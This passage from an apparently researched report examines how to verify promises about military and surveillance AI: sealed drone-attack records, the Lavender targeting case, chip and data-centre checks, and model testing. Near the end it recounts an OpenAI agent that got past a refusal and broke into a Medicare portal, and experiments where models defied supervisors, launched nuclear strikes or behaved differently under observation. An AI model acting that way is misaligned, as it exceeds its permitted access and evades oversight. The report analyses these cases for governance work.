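The host could run the exercise more slowly, or with more operators, than it would in combat. This deception has a drawback for the host, because troops who always practise with human approval will be less ready to fight without it. Even so, an exercise mostly shows how an army behaves when it knows foreign inspectors are watching.

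### Sealing the record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann concluded in 2013 that inspectors should stop trying to establish what a weapon can do, and should check afterwards who ordered a particular attack. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, who each hold a physical key.
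2. A device that they call a "glass box", because everyone would know its design, computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from an international body periodically collect the hashes. The state keeps the recordings.
5. If someone questions an attack, the state hands over the recording. The inspectors compute its hash again and compare the two.

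If the hashes match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack. The timestamps must show that the command came before the shot, and the hash on the weapon shows that it was in contact with the console. Anyone who stole the inspectors' database would get only hashes, which don't reveal what was recorded. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station just beforehand.

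Altmann expects states to hand over recordings only when they are no longer useful to an enemy, perhaps months later. Inspectors would choose some attacks at random and others because they looked suspicious. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record attacks by remote control.

The seal protects a recording from later changes, but it cannot show that the recording was genuine when the console made it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. A state could film an officer's hands on the controls while software issued the commands. It could also leave some weapons out of the scheme, and inspectors would miss those weapons' attacks because they could sample only attacks the state had registered.

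If jamming cuts a drone's link before the hash arrives, the drone's glass box will show a shot without an order, just as it would if the drone had attacked on its own. A state could blame jamming for every such gap. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study systematically how states might cheat.

This scheme still suits unilateral promises best, because a state could begin it without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes. A government accused of an autonomous attack could then release the recording, and the intermediary could confirm that it was genuine. The government could also release only the recordings that helped its case, so its refusals would be worth noting.

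Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, together with routine inspections and national intelligence, should make cheating not worth its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This was easier to believe when they wrote it. A drone that can finish its attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator now has an obvious and immediate use, which gives armies a reason to cheat.

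### Inspections on demand

Inspectors also need a way to investigate suspicions, and states must be willing to use it. States do not use the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) attribute this to the requirement that a state make the accusation. They say that challenges go unused when the suspect is backed by a great power. They propose an AI treaty that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use site visits to follow up on anomalies, some of which would trigger an inspection automatically.

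Anomalies in electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing could trigger inspections of data centres, but a drone's computer draws a few tens of watts at most and would not stand out. Inspections of weapons would need other automatic triggers, such as a missing hash or an attack too fast for its operators to have controlled.

Inspectors making a challenge would achieve more by demanding the records of a specific attack than by demanding quick entry to the base. A unit can restore its approved software before they arrive, but it cannot change a recording that it has already sealed.

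Inspectorates would also need people who can understand those records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### What a human approval can mean

If all of this worked and every recording were genuine, the recordings would show that a person had approved each attack, but that approval could mean very little. An officer who approves 300 targets in an eight-hour shift without a break has an average of 96 seconds for each.

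| Time spent on each target | Targets approved in an eight-hour shift | Shifts one officer needs for 37,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 26 |
| 96 seconds | 300 | 123 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 771 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 9,250 |

Without seeing any records, outsiders can estimate the most time officers could have spent on each target, on average, if they know how many targets an army approved in a given period and roughly how many officers approved them. If 20 officers approved 6,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they spent an average of at most 96 seconds on each, whatever the rules required. Most targets may have received less time than that, because the officers may have spent most of the shift on a few hard cases.

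A single approval may also cover many targets. US Directive 3000.09 defines target selection as deciding to engage "an individual target or a specific group of targets". Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator would have to mark each target on a screen, or could just say "Go" when the software presented one group. They wanted commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment or on processed data. Few drone attacks could meet that standard, since even an ordinary digital camera processes its data. Looser standards leave each army to decide how much checking is enough.

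### Lavender

The best-known dispute about how much human checking is enough concerns Israel's war in Gaza. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation of an AI system of that name. Based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, it reported that at its peak the system had marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and possible targets. Before the war, according to Fortune (2024), the army approved killing such targets only after a thorough assessment had found that they were senior Hamas operatives.

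One officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine. He usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising the bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that speed and error rate, an officer would approve about 1,440 people in an eight-hour shift. About 144 of them would be errors, or fewer if he noticed that some were women.

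The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said that "Information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" (The Washington Times, 2024). It described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. It also told The Guardian that it strikes only military targets. A few days later, an IDF spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

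In both accounts a human approves each target, but they differ on how carefully that person looked. The army's statement does not settle this, because a rule that requires an independent examination does not show how long one took. The officers' account also has weaknesses, since only six officers spoke, all anonymously, and one man's 20 seconds may not have been typical. But an unconnected source gives it some support. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

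Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding concerns the quality of the tools' suggestions and doesn't show how many of them analysts rejected. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. If the checks were as hurried as the officers said, RUSI thinks the likely causes were fatigue, pressure to produce targets, and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer).

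Weapons inspectors would have missed the reported failure because it happened in an intelligence office, possibly long before an aircraft took off. Much of the bombing was by jets with pilots on board, so inspectors who examined the jets would have found human control. Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes would not have helped either, because they are for uncrewed weapons and record only the moments before an attack. A useful log would have to begin when software first proposes a name, and show what analysts saw, how long they looked at it, and how often they rejected a name.

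Inspectors could also test the analysts by planting false targets in an exercise. An analyst who catches half of all errors has only about a 3% chance of missing five planted ones in a row. But an exercise cannot reproduce the exhaustion and anger of a war, or the pressure from a commander demanding more targets.

Human control may also fail to protect anyone. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, an intelligence officer explains that the army used unguided bombs on "garbage targets" because it did not want to use expensive ones. That human decision probably killed more bystanders than using guided bombs would have.

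### Limits that can be seen from outside

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate states' ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that armed forces will use AI for highly secret purposes. But under the same assumptions, they still judged that states could verify rules on data centres within five years.

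One explanation is a combination of technical limits and political sensitivity, which is worst for devices that are both mobile and secret. A data centre stays in one place, where both sides can guard the monitoring equipment, but a drone carries its computer towards an enemy who may capture it. Soldiers would also worry that a monitoring device might reveal the drone's position or give hackers a way in. The software is more sensitive than a warhead count, because someone who knows how a drone recognises a tank can build a decoy to fool it. Inspecting such devices therefore involves a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

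Instead of detailed rules for how weapons behave, states could choose cruder ones that are easier to check. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight or payload. A state worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could seek a ban on all armed small drones, whatever their software. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check.

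Inspectors could check larger drones for bomb bays, machine guns, or underwing fittings that hold weapons. But a ban on everything that might be autonomous would also cover weapons that humans control. Altmann would prefer to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, though he admits it is too late because about 40 countries already have armed drones. A limit on small armed drones would now also face resistance, because both armies in Ukraine depend on them.

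Rules about how a weapon behaves are easier to verify than rules about whether a human controls it. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships. A navy could promise that its armed uncrewed boats would stay a set distance from foreign warships. The foreign crews could check this with their own radar, regardless of whether a person or a program was steering. A software update could change the boats' behaviour overnight, but the crews would see the change.

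This approach fails where there is nothing to see, as in Lamberth and Scharre's example of AI in nuclear command and control. Britain's 2022 promise to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons has the same problem, because its missile submarines would look the same to a foreign navy whether or not Britain kept the promise.

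## Can checks on chips and data centres show what AI is used for?

Inspectors would find a data centre much easier to check than a drone because it stays in one place and depends on specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Most research on verifying rules for AI therefore concerns compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed counting the chips, monitoring the traffic between them and rerunning samples of their computations. A foreign government worried about surveillance or targeting needs to know which promises these methods could check.

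Checks on chips and data centres can support claims about how much compute a state has, how large a training run was, or what people use a finished model for. Training creates a model by adjusting its weights over large amounts of data, and running the finished model is called inference. Executive Order 14086 and the Shenzhen statement concern use, but most of the proposals deal with the amount of compute and the size of training runs, because their designers were mainly worried about very powerful future models.

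Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four parts: establishing that the state described its large computing jobs truthfully, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that the state left no large data centre off its list. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever part the inspectors do worst, so a perfect count of the chips is of little use if inspectors can't tell what the chips are used for.

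### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to count AI chips that needs no new technology. Each state declares its AI data centres and registers the chips in them. Inspectors visit, check the identifiers of a random sample and install cameras, so that nobody can move chips out unseen between visits. American officials already do a limited version of this when they check chips sold abroad.

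New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory. But millions were already in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Satellites might not find the unrecorded chips, because an AI data centre looks much like any other data centre from above and a state could build one underground.

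A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places would send it a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The chip would sign each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make a computer elsewhere reply as if it were the chip. It is unclear whether current chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

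### Measuring a training run

A count sets an upper limit on what a state could have trained. To find out what it did train, inspectors would have to account for the chips' working hours. The main proposal combines sealed records with repeated samples:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves the model, the data and the settings, and gives inspectors a hash of each file.
2. Inspectors choose some segments of the run at random.
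3. The operator sends the files for those segments to a data centre that both sides trust, where the hashes show whether anyone has changed them.
4. Chips there repeat each segment and compare the result with the operator's next saved copy.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.
6. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that the confirmed jobs explain. If too few remain for a forbidden training run, the state passes.

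Both sides would have to secure the trusted data centre. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves, including radio signals and the staff's storage devices. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides build the data centre together on neutral ground.

The accounting is inexact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations although the chips performed 1.5 times as many. A dishonest operator could claim that hidden work was this kind of repetition, or invent records of training that never happened.

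A cruder method would make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that run a text model can work in small groups and send out little more than the text. Inspectors could restrict each group of, say, 128 chips to a slow outside connection and use cameras to confirm that nobody rewired it. They would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could set this up within a year using existing equipment, though better methods for training over slow connections might make it ineffective.

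Sensors that measure the chips' power use could also indicate the type of work being done. On their own they are easy to fool, because a state could make training look like inference by slowing it down by about 20%, a slowdown it could tolerate. They work better if inspectors first read the code of an approved job and record its power use, then return only when the readings change.

### Attestation

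Attestation comes closer to showing what a model does. It is a record, signed by the hardware, of the software or model running on it. When the chip starts, it loads only approved basic software, then computes a hash of the model and its code and signs the hash with its private key. An inspector who has tested a model can compare hashes to confirm that the same model is running elsewhere.

Some of the technology for such checks is on sale. Nvidia's H100 chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But the pilot was a mild test, because the laboratory cooperated. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies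 of this type. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current and next-generation AI chips would withstand a state determined to cheat. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because their scheme does not rely on the chip alone. Both sides would inspect all the hardware and then watch it continuously, which would make physical tampering much harder. They also propose putting checking equipment in the network, where it could hash all the traffic. They think separate devices of this kind might take only months to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues warn that the most revealing network taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

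Another design, FlexHEG, encloses the AI chip and a small secure processor in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could log the chip's work or block forbidden jobs. Funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, a very small sum compared with the cost of the chips it would guard.

| Mechanism | What it can show | What it still needs | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
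|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Amount of compute | Access to sites | Under 1 year |
| Location by signal timing | Amount of compute | Well-protected keys | 2–4 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That no large training run took place | Network equipment and cameras | Under 1 year |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Size and content of training runs | A trusted data centre; defences against invented records | 1–5 years |
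| Power and network readings | Whether chips are doing an approved job | Temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| FlexHEG | Size of training runs; possibly use | New hardware | 2–5 years |
| Attestation | Which model is running | Stronger chip security | 1–4 years |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Potentially any of these | Safe channels and access to staff | Under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates. They also assume that governments would pursue the work as urgently as the United States responded to the attacks of September 2001, so the estimated years count from the decision to do so, not from 2024.

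Baker and colleagues describe six layers of tools, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself if states built it fully. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors combined with repeated samples. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. States could set up these last three fairly quickly. For example, employees could privately read part of their employer's declaration and meet inspectors regularly, so that a request for a meeting would not single anyone out. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

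### Reading 50 million people's messages

All six layers are meant for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Surveillance may need fewer chips. Suppose an intelligence agency has a model read 20,000 tokens (word fragments) a day from each of 50 million people. That is about 15,000 English words per person, roughly as many as a person speaks in a day. The model would process a trillion tokens a day, or about 11.6 million a second. At 10,000 tokens a second per chip, this would take about 1,160 chips, or 0.6% of a cluster of 200,000.

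The speed is an assumption, but the chip's rating gives a rough check on it. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for AI. A model needs about two operations per weight to read one token. If software keeps the chip working at 40% of its rating, the chip reads 0.4 × 990 trillion ÷ (2 × the number of weights) tokens each second.

| Weights in the model | Tokens each chip reads per second | Chips needed | Share of a 200,000-chip cluster |
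|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 25,000 | 470 | 0.2% |
| 20 billion | 9,900 | 1,170 | 0.6% |
| 70 billion | 2,800 | 4,100 | 2% |
| 400 billion | 500 | 23,400 | 12% |

The assumed speed therefore fits a fairly small model. An agency could use one to pick out suspicious messages and send only those to a larger model. Newer chips are faster than the H100, and many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Both would reduce the numbers, while transcribing phone calls would increase them.

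A limit on training compute would miss this programme. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The agency's 20-billion-weight model would perform that many in about eight months of reading messages, but the threshold covers only training. The agency may also have downloaded the model instead of training it.

A limit on cluster size would have to be very low. Scher and Thiergart discuss registering data centres that draw more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, and estimate that there are thousands to tens of thousands of such centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might instead confine checks to projects with hundreds of thousands of chips, which would exempt everything in the table. The agency could easily avoid even the one-megawatt limit by spreading the work over ten sites with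 about 116 chips each, because the chips reading one person's messages need no connection to those reading another's.

Slow connections would not stop it either. At the assumed speed, a group of 128 chips takes in about 1.3 million tokens, or roughly 31 megabits, a second, which is less than many home broadband lines carry. The restriction is supposed to let text through. It could hinder the live analysis of video, but also ordinary video services.

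Inspectors with access to detailed records could still find the chips. In the 200,000-chip cluster, a random sample of 520 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,160. Baker and colleagues think network taps and security features in the chips might reveal work on this scale. They expect less from the other layers, because few people would know about a small programme and sensors are too imprecise. With a 3% margin of error, the sensors could miss 6,000 chips.

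Even if inspectors found the right chips and the attestation was genuine, they would learn only that a certain language model was reading messages. Like a cloud company's billing records, the checks would not show whose messages they were, how many people were involved or why the agency had chosen them.

Scher and Thiergart say that checking inference requires inspectors to know about every running copy of a model and to confirm that the agreed safeguards apply to each. They think the most promising way to do this is to keep the weights inside a few closely guarded data centres. That might work for a company's most valuable model but would not work for one that anybody can download, and even a guarded model can change after inspectors have approved it.

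A state could make its promise easier to check by putting a number in it, such as a promise that its models would read the messages of no more than 100,000 people a day. Software in a trusted data centre could count the people in a sealed log and report only whether the total was within the limit. The log would have to be complete, and the software would need a reliable way to match accounts to people. The count could not show whether the state had good reason to watch any of them. But it could distinguish a programme that reads 100,000 people's messages from one that reads 50 million people's, which none of the limits on compute can do.

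### Opening a military or intelligence data centre

Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate for data centres also covers secret computations. Their design depends on mutual inspection and continuous monitoring of the hardware, so it may still be hard to persuade an intelligence agency to accept it.

Scher and Thiergart point out that access can replace technology, since inspectors who can read all the code running on a group of chips don't need a sensor to classify it. But intelligence agencies are the operators least likely to allow that, so checking their AI use would require the most advanced technical methods, which are also the furthest from ready. The data going into an agency's models would also reveal which cables or phones it has tapped.

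The checking equipment is also a risk. A foreign device attached to classified computers could secretly copy data or sabotage them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, take apart randomly chosen devices and keep all the devices off the internet. These measures might reassure a company, but they are less likely to reassure a security service, which knows from its own work how much someone can hide in hardware.

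Location adds to the difficulty, because inspectors visiting an AI cluster inside a military headquarters would also see other parts of the headquarters. Harack and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, advise states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. For armed forces that want to keep locations secret, Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would check and monitor each container, and the armed forces could move it to an undisclosed location. Nobody has yet shown how to keep monitoring a container without knowing where it is.

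Baker and colleagues also note that small models are often enough for narrow military tasks. They think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of the data used to train a large model, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a small violation would not need much compute. Many promises about surveillance and targeting are absolute, so even a small violation would break them.

### What a state can offer alone

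These schemes depend on an agreement. The inspected state has to declare its data centres, hand over files, accept devices and help to run the trusted data centre. The two sides also need a rule precise enough for software to test. A one-sided pledge provides none of this. Without cooperation, a foreign government can estimate how many chips and how much electrical power a state has, but Harack and colleagues doubt that even hacking and espionage could give it a reliable, continuing view of the work done in the state's data centres.

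A state that has made a pledge could still volunteer some evidence. It could publish the number of AI chips its defence and intelligence agencies operate, which other governments could compare with exporters' records. It could separate its AI data centres from weapons sites now, which would make later inspections less intrusive. It could also invite foreign experts to test attestation on a civilian government system, then use the same equipment on a classified one.

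An agency could also seal its query logs, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed for recordings of drone attacks, by giving a neutral party a hash of each day's log. If someone later accused the agency of mass surveillance, it could open the log in a trusted data centre. As with the drone recordings, the hash would not show that the log was complete.

The IAEA has a formal channel for voluntary information on nuclear safeguards. States can use it to report trade and materials beyond what their agreements require, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Krawec thinks AI companies could adopt a similar practice fairly soon, if enough of them were willing. She considers compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them.

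### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA's approach also offers a way to combine weak evidence. Roughly once a year, it draws conclusions about a country's nuclear programme as a whole by comparing what the state reports, what inspectors find and what the agency learns elsewhere, including from the press and other governments. Even if a factory passes every inspection, analysts may have questions if the country imports more of some material than its declared factories could use.

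The same comparison would work for chips. Suppose exporters' records show that 250,000 chips reached a country, inspectors count 238,000, and the government documents that it scrapped 7,000. The 5,000 unaccounted for would be enough to read 50 million people's messages with the 70-billion-weight model in the table, even if every declared data centre had passed its inspection.

When nuclear material is missing, inspectors can compare the amount with the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. That figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. There is no equivalent figure for chips. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier over time as chips improve and software needs fewer operations, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of missing chips that they treat as a concern.

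Outside information has sometimes mattered more than what inspectors found themselves. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA had no power to punish Iran, so it reported the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

Krawec describes how the agency monitors public sources. Its software searches news, government documents, scientific papers and social media for relevant terms and updates the collection twice a day. It labels each item by country and ranks it by likely relevance, and analysts responsible for particular countries then keep or discard it. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI and considers it highly feasible because researchers could build one without any state's consent.

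A foreign government could use this approach to judge another state's promise not to read its own citizens' messages in bulk. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the state is breaking the promise. It then learns that the state's interior ministry has bought 3,000 chips, hired transcription engineers and signed a contract to store phone calls, and that police have begun to question people about private conversations. If each discovery is twice as likely when the state is breaking its promise as when it is keeping it, and the four are independent, the estimate rises to 80%. If all four come from one unreliable source, they count as one discovery, and the estimate rises only to 33%.

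This kind of judgement depends heavily on whose information the analysts trust. In the 2010s Russia and some other member states objected to the IAEA's approach, partly because it let the agency use intelligence from rival governments. A finding on surveillance would probably provoke more objections, since most governments able to supply secret evidence also run large surveillance programmes.

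## What do advanced AI models change?

When plutonium is missing from a country's accounts, the IAEA knows what to worry about because the material has few uses, whereas missing AI chips could be used for almost anything. Many of the models that armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy are general-purpose, so the same model can plan deliveries, translate documents, sort intercepted messages and propose targets. Suppliers also replace these models every few weeks, and some models act in ways that nobody ordered.

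### One model for many jobs

Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235 and a bomb needs about 90%, so an inspector can learn something about the purpose of uranium by measuring its enrichment. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on why competing states fail to cooperate, says there is no such measurement for AI because civilian and military projects use the same models, training techniques and hardware. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists three American defence contractors that have formed partnerships with makers of civilian AI: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

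A state can forbid a use of AI without forbidding the technology, as wiretapping laws do with telephones, so the preprint goes too far when it concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible". But inspectors would have no forbidden object to look for. Suppose an army uses a language model to read its drivers' reports and list the position, load and arrival time of every lorry. It could give the same model an enemy's intercepted radio traffic and get a list of targets, changing only the data and the use of the answer.

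Inspectors might look for a difference in how developers trained the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule against frontier models specialised for military purposes could limit training data, for example by restricting training on weapons data. Such a limit could catch a model trained to recognise aircraft from their radar signatures. It would miss a general model that received the weapons data after training, as part of a question.

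Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting compute for military AI only. They hypothesise that danger rises with compute more reliably in military systems than in AI generally. They have not yet tested this, and inspectors would first have to establish which chips were doing military work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a chip in FlexHEG, a tamper-proof casing for AI chips, could not easily recognise a military use and lock itself, because it could hardly tell whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

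Inspectors would learn more from how a model is set up than from the model itself. They could ask which databases it can read, what standing instructions it has, and which other systems act on its output. A translation model connected to a police arrest list warrants more questions than the same model in a foreign ministry's press office. This setup is much easier to understand than billions of weights, but an engineer can change it in an afternoon.

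### What a fingerprint proves

Inspectors who have tested a model can use attestation to confirm that the army is still running the same one. Attestation compares hashes, which contain no information about the model's behaviour, so it cannot reveal faults that the inspectors missed in testing.

A matching hash also verifies only what was hashed. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, but also on the operator's written instructions for each task, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can use. An operator could change "propose a strike only if two sources confirm the target" to "propose a strike if one source confirms the target" without altering the weights. Inspectors could also hash the instructions and the connecting code, but not the messages and images that the model will receive later.

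Retraining changes the hash too, whether an army has trained the model to recognise a new type of vehicle or to stop raising doubts about civilians nearby. Inspectors would have to test the model again to find out which. If a unit retrained its model every two weeks, they would need 26 rounds of testing a year. The army could promise to freeze the model instead, but a frozen model becomes less accurate as the enemy changes its equipment and camouflage. The neutron benchmark for the SS-25, by contrast, stayed valid because the missile continued to carry one warhead.

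A cheaper arrangement would be for inspectors to keep a secret set of test cases and test every new version on them in a data centre that both sides trust. Only the number of failures would need to leave the data centre. The value of a pass would depend on how many cases there were and how closely they resembled real use.

### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians usually take the largest plausible failure rate to be the value of p that would produce n passes in a row only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

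| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures allowed in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

An error rate of one in a thousand might be tolerable in translating documents but not in deciding whom to bomb, and many promises about AI allow no exceptions at all. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, somebody would have to judge three million answers and find no failures. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's work. One failure in 3,000 tests would leave room for a true rate of about 0.16%, compared with 0.1% if there were none.

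These figures overstate how much the tests show, because real test cases are rarely independent. If inspectors wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, they would have 3,000 cases. But if the model handled every rewording of a scenario the same way, they would have learned about as much as from 30 tests, which could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The cases may also leave out the situations that matter most. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. If one situation in 10,000 is that unusual, 3,000 cases chosen at random have only about a 26% chance of including even one. Testers can write unusual cases deliberately, but only those they can imagine. Fujimoto and Benz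 also cite experiments in which some models behaved differently when they appeared to be under observation.

It is fair to test a model 3,000 times before trusting it, even though armies do not do this with officers. Officers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model's fault is present in every copy. If an army runs 500 copies, all of them may misread the same unusual uniform on the same morning.

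### Breaking a promise by accident

Tests like these mostly concern a model's answers, but an AI agent also carries out tasks in many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as a web browser. A state that uses agents could therefore break a promise without anyone in its government intending to.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read some of the portal's internal program files and settings,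 listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, describing the impact as "relatively minor".

Canberra took much longer to hear about the intrusion than the agent took to carry it out. The dates below come mostly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament and that *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) put in order.

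| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
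| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach of the Australian government health portal only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July, which led it to search the records of billions of earlier runs for similar behaviour. It told ITPro it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". It emailed its notification to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and agreed that without the email the breach might never have come to light (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian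 inquiry*). The government's own systems had missed the breach, and Albanese said investigators would look into why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

The agent in this case belonged to a company, and no government had promised Australia anything. But suppose an intelligence agency had promised to stay out of an ally's health databases, then gave an agent the same research task. The agency's director could sign an assurance, answer questions at a joint review and testify to a domestic watchdog, all truthfully as far as anyone there knew, while the agent was copying the files. These checks depend on officials knowing what their systems have done.

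An accident can still count as a breach. Under the customary law of state responsibility, a state answers for its armed forces and agencies even when they exceed their orders, and other states do not usually have to prove that it meant to break an obligation. How courts would apply this to an AI agent is untested. Most promises about AI are not legally binding, so the ally would have to decide how far to believe an explanation it could not check. A state could also falsely blame the agent for a deliberate operation. The best evidence would be a sealed record of what officials had asked the agent to do, like the decision logs proposed for drones.

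Even an honest state may struggle to give a satisfactory explanation of what its AI system did. Fujimoto and Benz cite the policy researcher Chris Meserole, who argues that if an AI system caused an accident that looked like an act of aggression, the situation would be very hard to defuse. Governments normally settle a misunderstanding by exchanging evidence until they agree on what went wrong. A government that cannot explain why its model acted as it did, or guarantee that it will not do so again, can do little to reassure the other side.

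Fujimoto and Benz also describe experiments in which researchers gave language models control of imaginary countries. In the first, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, and most showed rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. In a later experiment, some of the twelve newer models tested launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if states deployed such models. The experiments are weak support for this broad claim, because they gave the models an authority to launch that governments say they reserve for people, and developers have since replaced nearly all the models tested. The Australian case is milder but better evidence, since the agent broke into a real government's server.

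### Who has to tell whom

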